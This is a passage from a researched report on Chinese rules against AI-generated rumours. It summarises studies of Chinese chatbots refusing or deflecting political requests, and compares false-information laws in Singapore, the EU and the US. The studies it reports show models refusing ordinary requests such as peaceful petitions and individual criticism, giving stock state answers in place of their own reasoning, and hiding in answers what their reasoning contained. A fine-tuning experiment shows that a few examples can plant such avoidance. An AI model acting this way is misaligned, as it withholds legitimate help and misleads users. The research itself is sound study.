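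On June 9, 2026, the CAC announced penalties against several accounts for false military information made with AI. One account had invented a pregnant woman whose husband died on a military mission, then urged viewers to like and share her story. Another had made a video of a person in uniform pointing a gun at the camera and threatening to shoot, and others had mocked public figures connected with the armed forces. Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, reports that the CAC objected both to misleading the public and to damaging the military's image. Mockery can damage that image without making any factual claim.

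In May, five agencies issued rules for multichannel networks (MCNs), companies that plan, produce, distribute and promote content for people with public accounts. The rules took effect on September 1 and go further beyond false information. According to state television, MCNs must register as such, appoint someone responsible for content and employ enough staff to manage it. The list of prohibited conduct applies to both MCNs and the accounts they have under contract, at least in the provision on online abuse that 钛媒体 quotes.

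*China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules* (Zheng, 2026) gives several items from that list. The rules bar agencies and their creators from inventing topics to confuse the public, spreading fake or speculative information, recycling old news to mislead people, and "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information". Speculative information may turn out to be right, and negative information can be entirely true. If a creator made a video compiling 50 genuine complaints about a car's brakes, its legality would depend on what officials consider malicious.

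These rules exist because penalizing one account does little to stop a business that produces rumors in bulk, like the group behind the false claim of a food-delivery ban in Guangzhou. Li Huaisheng, who directs an internet law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the rules aimed to move the industry from chasing traffic to following the law, without restricting its growth. An agency that breaks the rules can lose access to a platform or pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Guizhou Radio and Television Station's *多娃彩妞来普法 动静说法Q&A丨互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务机构违规操作，会被怎么罚？* (2026). Especially serious cases can lead to criminal liability.

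The day before the rules took effect, Zhejiang's regulator gathered platforms and agencies in Hangzhou and gave them self-inspection checklists. In its account of the meeting, the regulator also urged livestream hosts to focus on high-quality, positive content. An agency with contracts to protect may find it easiest to comply by dropping a creator who covers accidents and complaints.

Two other rules that took effect on September 1 concern AI more directly. Short serial dramas made with AI now need a notice in every episode. A national customer service standard bars businesses from refusing to keep a promise just because an AI system made it, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). That differs from the Hangzhou ruling on the chatbot that offered a user 100,000 yuan, although that chatbot was a general-purpose one, not one handling customer service for a business.

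### What removal counts measure

Removals rose from 960,000 in the first phase of 2025 to 6 million in the first phase of 2026. The 2026 phase had new targets and there was far more AI content, so the increase does not mean that false information grew sixfold. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. Removals could therefore have risen even if the share of bad content fell.

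The counts are also hard to compare. For every account penalized, the CAC reported about 260 removed items in June 2025, 40 in February 2026, 230 in July and 115 in September. It is more likely that many items came from accounts that kept operating, or that platforms counted in different ways, than that the accounts behaved very differently. If 10,000 people repost the same fake flood video, a platform could record one falsehood or 10,000 removals, and the CAC does not explain which it uses.

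By June 12, 2025, Shanghai had reported the removal of more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). These figures are equal to 85 percent of the items and more than three-quarters of the products in the national totals that the CAC announced later that month. Shanghai's regulator supervises platforms with users all over the country, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, so its figures partly reflect where companies have their offices rather than where the content was made.

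The totals are reasonable evidence that platforms delete a great deal and that the CAC can make them do it quickly. They are very weak evidence of accuracy, because they count deleted true reports along with fakes, and the CAC publishes no breakdown by type of violation and no count of posts that platforms restored after a complaint. An independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of the removed posts to estimate how many were false, and a second sample of the posts left up to estimate how much false information remains online.

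## Experiments on what Chinese models refuse, omit and repeat

The CAC counts the posts that platforms delete but publishes no count of the answers that chatbots withhold, so researchers question the models and study their replies. They have found that Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and that many of the Chinese models' answers repeat official positions or avoid the subject. But most of the questions concern dissidents, protests and Taiwan, so the findings are weaker evidence of how a chatbot handles a disputed death toll.

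### Refused questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The American ones were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2. Each question asked for basic information about a person, event, law or organization. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on social media. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

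When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, according to the topic breakdown in Pan and Xu's supplement. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders or historical events.

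Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, to check whether Chinese models were less capable or more cautious about everything. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which suggests that the subject matters more than general caution.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result from a stricter comparison. The researchers matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as manipulating an election, with 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity, on subjects such as hacking. The gap in refusals between four Chinese and four American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments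 produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

The two results are compatible, because a cautious company in any country might refuse to help rig an election, but few companies would refuse to explain who Liu Xiaobo was. The results also show how much national averages depend on which few models the researchers pick.

### Organizing and criticizing

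Liu and colleagues got more informative results by changing one feature of a request at a time. They tested ten models, including ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The 216 political requests came from an imaginary ordinary citizen and covered 18 policies. A request about the minimum wage, for example, mentioned Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. The citizen either supported or opposed the government, and wanted help either with organizing something peaceful and lawful, such as a petition or boycott, or with research and writing they would do alone.

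The design tests a theory by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, they found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together for collective action. Leaders can use criticism to learn about corrupt officials and failing policies. Coordination is more dangerous to them, because people are more willing to join a protest if they expect others to come. If this theory also describes chatbots, they should be cautious when asked about crowds, even crowds that support the government.

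| Requests in English | Refused by the four Chinese models | Refused by the four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Research or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The first three rows cover the same requests with different place names and a different term for the government. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels. General caution would not explain this difference. But American models also refused more often when the setting was China, possibly because organizing there is riskier for the user.

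The Chinese models refused 53.7 percent of requests to organize peaceful support for the government, compared with 23.6 percent of requests for individual work supporting it. A company that only wanted to suppress opposition would have no reason to refuse requests to organize support. For nonpolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, organizing raised refusals by only eight percentage points, so a general tendency to refuse organizing requests does not fully explain the gap. The pattern therefore fits the collective-action theory better than a simple rule against criticism.

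It also suggests that the rumor rules aren't the reason for such refusals. A request to organize a petition is neither true nor false, so a ban on false information can't explain why a model refuses it.

The theory fits less well where a citizen acting alone criticized the government. Chinese models refused 42 percent of these requests, even though the citizen wasn't organizing anyone. That average includes requests set in foreign and invented places, so it understates the refusal rate for those set in China. Models refused an average of 86.1 percent of all requests set in China, so they must have refused at least 44 percent of those involving individual criticism, and probably much more.

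At least three of the models seem able to tell criticism from organizing, so confusing the two probably doesn't explain their refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task correctly labeled individual political criticism 95 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that companies may refuse too much because they face worse consequences for a forbidden answer than for a needless refusal, or that training against other harmful requests may have made the models more likely to refuse political ones too. The first explanation fits the incentives in the 2023 Measures, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two. Whatever the reason, a chatbot that blocks individual criticism also deprives the government of the information that made such criticism worth tolerating.

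### Answers that avoid the question

Refusal counts miss answers that withhold help without openly refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, organizing raised refusals by 29 points, about the same as the 27 points in English. But 23 percent of the Chinese answers, compared with 2 percent of the English ones, deflected by sending users to official channels or hedging so heavily that they gave little help.

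Pan and Xu also looked for "completely inaccurate" answers, which missed the essential facts. DeepSeek gave them about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models in this part of the study. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

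The statement was more plausibly a hallucination caused by a lack of training data about Liu than something anyone at the company wanted the model to say. Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse data can cause such errors. If so, removing forbidden text from training data can create false information as well as prevent it.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer, so researchers can also look for omissions by comparing the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own online service, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of deleted articles, treating each as a social issue in China. The topics included 103 on COVID-19 and public health and 92 on incidents and disasters, so this study comes closest to the subjects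 of China's rumor laws.

Twelve topics produced only a blank reply or the error message "Content Exists Risk". For another 72, the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer used none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. Legal institutions, politics and history were the most affected subjects, while environmental and technological topics were not affected.

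Looking for missing keywords is a crude test, because an answer can discuss a flood without using the word, or repeat the word while avoiding the question. Qiu and colleagues therefore also had another DeepSeek model, V3, write answers from R1's reasoning. Compared with V3's answers, R1's played down government transparency, accountability and civic mobilization, and sometimes used more of the language of state propaganda. This is useful evidence that something changed between R1's reasoning and its answers. But V3 comes from the same company, so it is not a neutral standard, and two models would word their answers differently even without censorship.

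The online service could have filtered R1's answers after the model wrote them. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the downloadable version, which runs on a user's own computer, without DeepSeek's servers. The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects that R1 avoided but three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of them. For the rest, it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock statement favorable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

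Naseh and colleagues chose these prompts because R1 avoided them, so the prompts don't show how often R1 avoids a typical question. To measure that, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 avoided every question on 66 topics and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of the late 1950s that led to mass famine, it avoided two-thirds.

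The figures for DeepSeek's models therefore vary enormously:

| Model | Questions | What counted as avoidance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 DeepSeek model | 145 political questions in Chinese | Refusal | About 36% |
| R1, online | 646 topics from deleted articles, in Chinese | No answer | 1.9% |
| R1, online | The same 646 topics | No keyword in the answer | 11.1% |
| R1, downloadable version | 2,880 questions on 96 sensitive topics, in English | Refusal or stock statement | 100% on 66 topics |
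| V3 | 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoided | Refusal or stock statement | 13.4% |

Much of this variation comes from which questions the studies ask and how they define censorship. A stock statement about Taiwan passes the keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan", but Naseh and colleagues count it as censorship. A figure for the percentage of answers DeepSeek censors is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

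DeepSeek used V3 in developing R1, so V3's much lower rate suggests that much of R1's avoidance came from later training. A small amount of training can be enough to cause avoidance. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples and trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. The model then avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its math and science scores changed little. It also became more likely to avoid other sensitive subjects, so a company that trains a model to give one official answer may unintentionally change its answers on other subjects.

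### Language and state media

A model learns partly from text that Chinese censors have shaped, which could make its answers more restrictive in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, even from American models, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the increase in refusals for requests set in China was about 42 points lower in Chinese than in English, and the rise in deflections explains only part of this.

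Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers about Taiwan differ by language. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions in English and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. An answer failed if it repeated certain phrases from Beijing, avoided the question, or did not acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government.

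DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages, and none of the six Chinese models scored above six. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got all ten right in both. Several other American models did slightly worse in Chinese.

The scores combine simple facts, such as the name of Taiwan's president, with the political dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty, where a model that only described both sides' positions could fail. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max for the date of Taiwan's National Day, the service returned an error. This was the most revealing failure because the question leaves little room for dispute.

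Ko draws stronger conclusions than ten questions can support. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko takes as a possible sign of deliberate propaganda for foreigners. Ko's statistical test gives a 4.6 percent probability of a difference this large occurring by chance, but an exact test, which is more suitable for such small numbers, gives 12.5 percent. Another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did better in English. Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but the results table shows only 12. The other five had the same outcome in both languages on every question.

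Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, provide much better evidence about training data. They collected articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or an official study app had distributed, then searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for matching passages. More than three million of its Chinese documents, about 1.6 percent, contained a match. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

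To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained separate copies of Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on three kinds of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. With enough scripted news, the model's answer to whether China was an autocracy changed from yes to no.

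The copies started out identical, so the change can be attributed to the training text. The experiment can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because the developer of such a model uses a different mix of data and trains it further afterwards.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same political questions in Chinese and English and had nine research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time, but saw no difference on subjects unrelated to China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the 2023 Measures are unlikely to explain the difference. Official positions can therefore reach a model through its training data without an order from a regulator.

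The study measured whether answers favored the government but did not measure their accuracy. A model trained on many copies of an official death toll will probably repeat it, but none of these experiments tested that.

### False information as a filter category

None of these studies measures how often a model calls a documented event a rumor. The closest category is what Pan and Xu call refutation, a type of inaccurate answer in which the model disputes the question. When they asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information" in China identifying him as one, and added that everyone must obey the law and protect national security. The model used the lack of official information as a reason to doubt a well-documented fact, much as the police in Wuhan relied on a health bulletin to reject Li Wenliang's warning.

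False information appears by name in the filters that some developers place around their models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such filter from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3Guard is a separate, smaller model that reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer, rates it safe, controversial or unsafe, and assigns any problem to a category. Anyone can download and use it.

One of its nine categories, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers only deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, though the name suggests a ban on whole subjects. The information must also be "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or harming society.

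Taken literally, this is narrower and clearer than Chinese law, which never defines a rumor. It excludes accurate criticism, unverified reports and peaceful petitions, and gives no special weight to an official denial. A filter that worked this way would have allowed much of what Chinese models refused in these experiments.

A filter built like Qwen3Guard probably could not follow the definition. To create training examples, the developers had language models write requests around keywords for each category. Several Qwen models then voted on whether the examples were safe, and the developers compared the votes with a small set that people had labeled. The report describes no step that checks a claim against evidence. The developers assigned the "controversial" rating during training when a strict and a lenient version of the filter disagreed, so the rating doesn't mean that the facts are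 uncertain.

Another version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer piece by piece as the chatbot writes it. This lets a company stop harmful instructions early, but the filter may also block a claim before the chatbot writes the evidence that follows.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) lists regional political terms among the main causes of errors in existing filters. The researchers developed a filter for Taiwan at the laboratories of Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications company, so they had an interest in showing that Taiwan needed its own product. The problem is still plausible, because a word that is routine in Taipei can be provocative in Beijing.

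*SingGuard* (2026) describes another filter, which has an explicit category for political rumors. The category covers "fabricated or distorted claims" about subjects such as government institutions, policies and elections. "Distorted" is a looser standard than "demonstrably untrue", because it could cover an accurate claim that leaves out context. But SingGuard has separate categories for subversion, unrest, sensitive history and attacks on politicians. If a company used these categories and kept records, an auditor could see whether it had blocked an answer as false or as subversive.

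Public definitions don't show which filter a Chinese chatbot uses. Liu and colleagues counted content-inspection errors from Alibaba's service as refusals. These errors show that the service ran a check outside the model, but Liu and colleagues do not identify the filter. A company could use Qwen3Guard for some purposes and a much broader list of forbidden subjects for others.

### Law, data or company choices

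Pan and Xu think Chinese companies restrict political answers to comply with the law. They quote some direct support from a CAC account of the 2025 campaign against AI misuse, according to which companies including the security firm 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. This is good evidence that regulators want such blocking, but it does not show how much of the difference between models is due to the law.

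Release dates also suggest that regulation may play a role. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 Measures took effect and refused 10 percent of the questions, while the later Chinese models refused between 32 and 60 percent. American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. But the comparison relies on a single early model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain its lower rate. They say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

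Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own work. Changing "Lyon" to "Guangzhou" shows that the place causes a model to refuse, but it doesn't show how the model came to treat the two places differently. A Chinese model differs from an American one in its training data, its developers' choices, its expected customers and the laws that apply to it. Comparing more models from each country would make the averages more reliable but wouldn't separate these causes.

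Even proof that the 2023 Measures cause refusals would not show that the rumor rules were responsible, because Article 4 bans subversion, separatism and harm to China's image as well as false information. A company might block a question about Tiananmen for any of these reasons, or because regulators had asked about it in a test. The national standard also requires models to refuse some requests and to follow "mainstream perception", so a stock answer could come from either requirement.

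These results date quickly. Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models were more than two years old when their article appeared. In Ko's test, Google's score in Chinese rose from six with Gemini 2.0 Flash to nine with Gemini 3 Pro. A company can also change an online filter without releasing a new model, though it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The exact percentages are therefore less likely to last than the pattern of extra caution about China, which appears in models from 2023 and 2026.

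### How to test the rumor rules

An experiment on rumors would have to choose claims by whether they are true and what officials have said about them, instead of by political subject. The useful cases are those where the evidence and the official position differ:

| Claim | Official position | Answer that follows the evidence | Answer that follows officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Confirmed | True | True |
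| True | Denied | True | False |
| False | Confirmed | False | True |
| False | Denied | False | False |
| Not yet settled | Denied | Unconfirmed | False |
| Not yet settled | No statement | Unconfirmed | Refusal or "rumor" |

Researchers can't use the first and fourth rows to distinguish the two kinds of answer, and most published rumor cases probably belong in the fourth. For the other rows, they would need claims that independent evidence later proved true or false. Li's warning would no longer work as a test, because current models have learned what happened afterward. Researchers would have to record models' answers while events were still unfolding and judge them later, using only the evidence available when the models answered.

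Experiments should include claims with little political content, such as reports about a contaminated food product. If a model denied true claims about politics but handled the food reports well, political sensitivity would explain the difference better than a general rule about rumors.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day could help show whether its answers depend on the evidence or on official statements. Researchers would check whether its answer changed after an official refutation, and would run the same test on claims that independent reporters had disproved but officials had not mentioned. If the chatbot responded equally to both, it would be following the evidence rather than officials, and the reverse would be true if it changed its answers only after official notices.

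Researchers could trace a change by also asking a downloaded copy of the same model, without web access. The refutation can't affect the copy, so if only the online chatbot changes its answer, the cause must be a filter, a search result or an update to the online model. The national standard's reference method calls for companies to update their keyword lists at least weekly, so a block within a few days of the refutation would suggest a filter.

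This would still not prove that the law was responsible, since a company might follow official refutations because it considers them reliable. The Measures apply to services for the public, so researchers could compare a company's public chatbot with the same model in a private business system. If the two had the same training and search tools but only the public one rejected true claims that officials had denied, that would be much stronger evidence that the law was the cause. A company's records of which answers it blocked and why would be even stronger evidence.

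## False information rules in Singapore, the European Union, the United States and India

Other governments also worry about false information and AI, but their rules differ in who decides that a statement is false, who is liable, whether control comes before or after publication, and what appeals are available. In China, police and regulators usually decide what is false, and both the user who posts a falsehood and the provider whose model generates it can be liable. Companies must test and filter models before release, and police and platforms act after publication. A person can contest a police penalty only after police impose it.

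### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) has been in force since October 2019. Any minister can order a correction if a false statement of fact has reached at least one person in Singapore online and the minister believes a correction is in the public interest. Under the Act, a statement is false even if it is only partly misleading, and the public interest includes preventing a loss of confidence in the government (Singapore Statutes Online, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, 2019). The minister can order a correction even if the person who made the statement did not know it was false.

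These definitions are still narrower than the Chinese idea of a rumor, because they cover only false or misleading claims. A minister cannot lawfully order a correction just because a claim is unverified.

The usual order in Singapore is a Correction Direction, which requires the recipient to publish a notice that the statement is false, normally with a link to the government's version. The recipient can leave the original statement online. After the comedian Sammy Obeid received a Correction Direction in 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in *Issuance of Correction Direction* that readers could compare both versions and "draw their own conclusions".

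The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases, with 146 Correction Directions and 39 orders for platforms to attach a notice to someone else's post. Ministers had never ordered an author to withdraw a statement or a platform to disable one, but internet providers had received five orders to block access to a site. Chinese police announced more than 8,000 online rumor cases in roughly the first half of 2026. Adjusted for population, China's yearly rate is about five times Singapore's. Chinese police can also detain people in cases where a Singaporean minister would normally order a notice.

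POFMA also makes it a crime to spread a harmful falsehood "knowing or having reason to believe" that it is false. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person used bots or fake accounts to spread it faster. In March 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Man to be charged with offences under the Penal Code and POFMA* (2026) announced three such counts against a man over online videos, along with charges of defamation and attempting to promote racial ill will. Singapore's law is stricter than China's on this point, because "reason to believe" covers some careless people, whereas China's crime of false disaster news covers people who pass on a story only if they know it is false.

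### An order over an article about the Attorney-General

On March 9, 2026, The Online Citizen, a news site that often criticizes the government, published an article about the appointment of Singapore's Attorney-General and shared it on Facebook and Instagram. Two weeks later, the law minister, Edwin Tong, decided that the article contained false statements and had a Correction Direction issued to Terry Xu of The Online Citizen and a company called Miao Yi Infotech. The direction, described in the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026), required notices on two websites, on both social media accounts and in The Straits Times, a national newspaper.

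The article could stay online, but the recipients had to pay for the notices. MDDI (2026) defended the newspaper notice in a joint statement with the law ministry, arguing that falsehoods also reach people who never saw the original post. The ministries described The Online Citizen as a persistent offender that had received 24 Correction Directions in six years. It had challenged three in court and lost each time.

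Xu could first ask Tong to cancel the order and, if Tong refused, appeal to the High Court. The court can set an order aside for only three reasons: the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. It cannot set an order aside merely because a correction was unnecessary. The order normally stays in force during the appeal, and anyone who ignores it without a reasonable excuse faces up to a year in prison.

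Few recipients of Pofma directions have appealed to the courts. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* reports that eight had done so by 2024. The courts dismissed six appeals, one recipient withdrew, and the opposition Singapore Democratic Party won in part, after which the government issued a new direction. The success rate is low probably both because ministers choose their cases carefully and because the grounds for appeal are narrow.

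The court can at least examine whether a statement is true, which no one did for Li Wenliang before he signed his reprimand. But the minister responsible for the subject decides first, as MDDI has explained to Parliament. That minister has the best access to the facts and often the strongest interest in denying them. In this case, a member of the government judged claims about an appointment the government had made.

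### AI videos of the prime minister

In early 2026, YouTube accounts posted AI-generated videos about Singapore, including one claiming that the resignation of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was "a foregone conclusion". The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) puts the number of videos at nearly 300. When an opposition member of parliament asked why ministers had not ordered a correction, MDDI (2026) replied that Singaporeans would recognize the stories as invented and that YouTube had already removed most of the videos it knew of.

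The Online Citizen contrasts this restraint with the law's use mainly against politicians, independent media and activists. The site has an interest in that complaint because it is a frequent target, but the government did require a newspaper notice over one article that same month and no notice over hundreds of fabricated videos. The government might reply that anonymous accounts abroad would ignore an order. But a minister could have ordered YouTube to attach notices to any videos still online.

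Another opposition member, Sylvia Lim, asked in May whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obviously fake. MDDI (2026) confirmed that POFMA covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) but did not mention any such tests. Singapore has a stricter rule for elections. Since 2024, it has banned online election advertising that uses AI or other digital methods to show candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do.

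POFMA is mostly used after content is published. In July, the government blocked 14 posts that used selected images of crowded streets and a religious festival to claim that Indians were overrunning the country. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space*, reports that a member of parliament then asked whether POFMA and a related law were too reactive. Goh Pei Ming, the minister of state for home affairs, replied that "going upstream" was one of the options, but did not describe a plan to test AI models.

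There is no known POFMA order against a company over a chatbot's answer, but the Act's wording may allow one. An answer counts as communication even if it reaches only one user, and the company need not know it is false. The exemption for internet intermediaries covers services that give access to other people's material, which describes a search engine better than a chatbot that generates its own text. But an order would have little effect if only one person had seen the answer. The Act does not require a company to fix its model or prevent the same error in later conversations.

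### The European Union's duties for large services

The European Union has no general ban on false statements, and no EU official is responsible for declaring individual claims false. Some member countries have narrower laws. In France, for example, a judge can order measures against falsehoods spread deliberately and on a massive scale in the three months before a national election, and must rule within 48 hours.

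The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. Disinformation can create such a risk even when it is legal. The company chooses the measures, and independent auditors review them each year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. A platform that removes a post must tell the author why. The author can complain to the platform, turn to an independent dispute body or sue.

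At the end of August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first AI chatbot in that category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has four months to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Those risks could include false answers. In 2024 the Commission had already asked Microsoft's Bing and other services how they dealt with hallucinations.

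This is the closest European counterpart to the Chinese provider's duty to prevent false output, but a company can comply without blocking any particular claim. For instance, it could make its chatbot cite sources and flag uncertain information about a recent flood. The company also has to consider freedom of expression, so its risk assessment should count needless refusals as a harm.

Enforcement has been slow and has not yet tested these duties on false statements. The first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against the social media platform X in late 2025, was for blue checkmarks and other breaches rather than false posts. Regulators said the checkmarks could expose users to scams. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has challenged the fine at the EU's General Court and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's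 challenge.

A second test involves Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which produced sexualized images of real people, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators can achieve with more contested content if they cannot enforce the law in a case this clear. False information is much more contested, because the Commission would have to show that a company's measures were inadequate without itself ruling on what is true.

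### Labels and the disinformation code

The EU's AI Act deals with the origin of content. Under Article 50, providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Organizations and professionals who use AI systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026) describes this as a transparency requirement rather than a restriction.

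The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, gave AI systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to mark their output, while systems placed on the market from August 2 had to do so immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The disclosure duties for users of AI systems also began on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Europe and China now both require visible notices and embedded marks.

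Most of Europe's specific commitments on false information are voluntary. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation contains 43 commitments, on subjects such as cutting off advertising money and labeling political ads. Any company can withdraw, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. Since July 1, 2025, the code has been part of the Digital Services Act's framework, which adds annual audits and makes the code a benchmark for judging whether a large service has reduced its risks. The first reports under the code's new status appeared in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

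Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that the code's stronger legal status led platforms to reconsider their commitments, since auditors were going to check them. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels organization that studies disinformation, objects that the code has no enforcement power of its own and does not define success. It argues that counts of deleted posts and banned accounts "measure activity rather than impact". The same criticism applies to the CAC's reports of millions of removals, although European researchers have more freedom than Chinese researchers to make it.

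### False speech in American courts

American law, unlike China's, starts from the presumption that false speech is protected. In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that law by six votes to three. Four justices concluded that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, and argued that the government could expose such lies by publishing a list of recipients. Two others agreed that the law was unconstitutional but would have allowed a narrower one.

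The ruling left many bans on lying in place, including those on fraud, perjury and defamation. These bans usually require a specific harm or an attempt to gain something. Congress replaced the law in 2013 with one that punishes people who falsely claim military honors to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

Some false alarms are also crimes in the United States. In April 2020, Christopher Perez, a Texas man, posted on Facebook that he had paid someone with COVID-19 to lick items in grocery stores. He had made this up, supposedly to keep people at home. A jury convicted him under a federal law on hoaxes about terrorism and biological weapons, and a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2022. His sentence was harsher than the penalty most people in China get for an online rumor, but it required a jury conviction.

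In 2024, California tried to apply similar reasoning to AI in elections with two laws. One allowed lawsuits against people who maliciously distributed deceptive, digitally altered election content, and the other required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws, as did X and other companies. That October, federal judge John Mendez called the distribution law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and suspended most of it.

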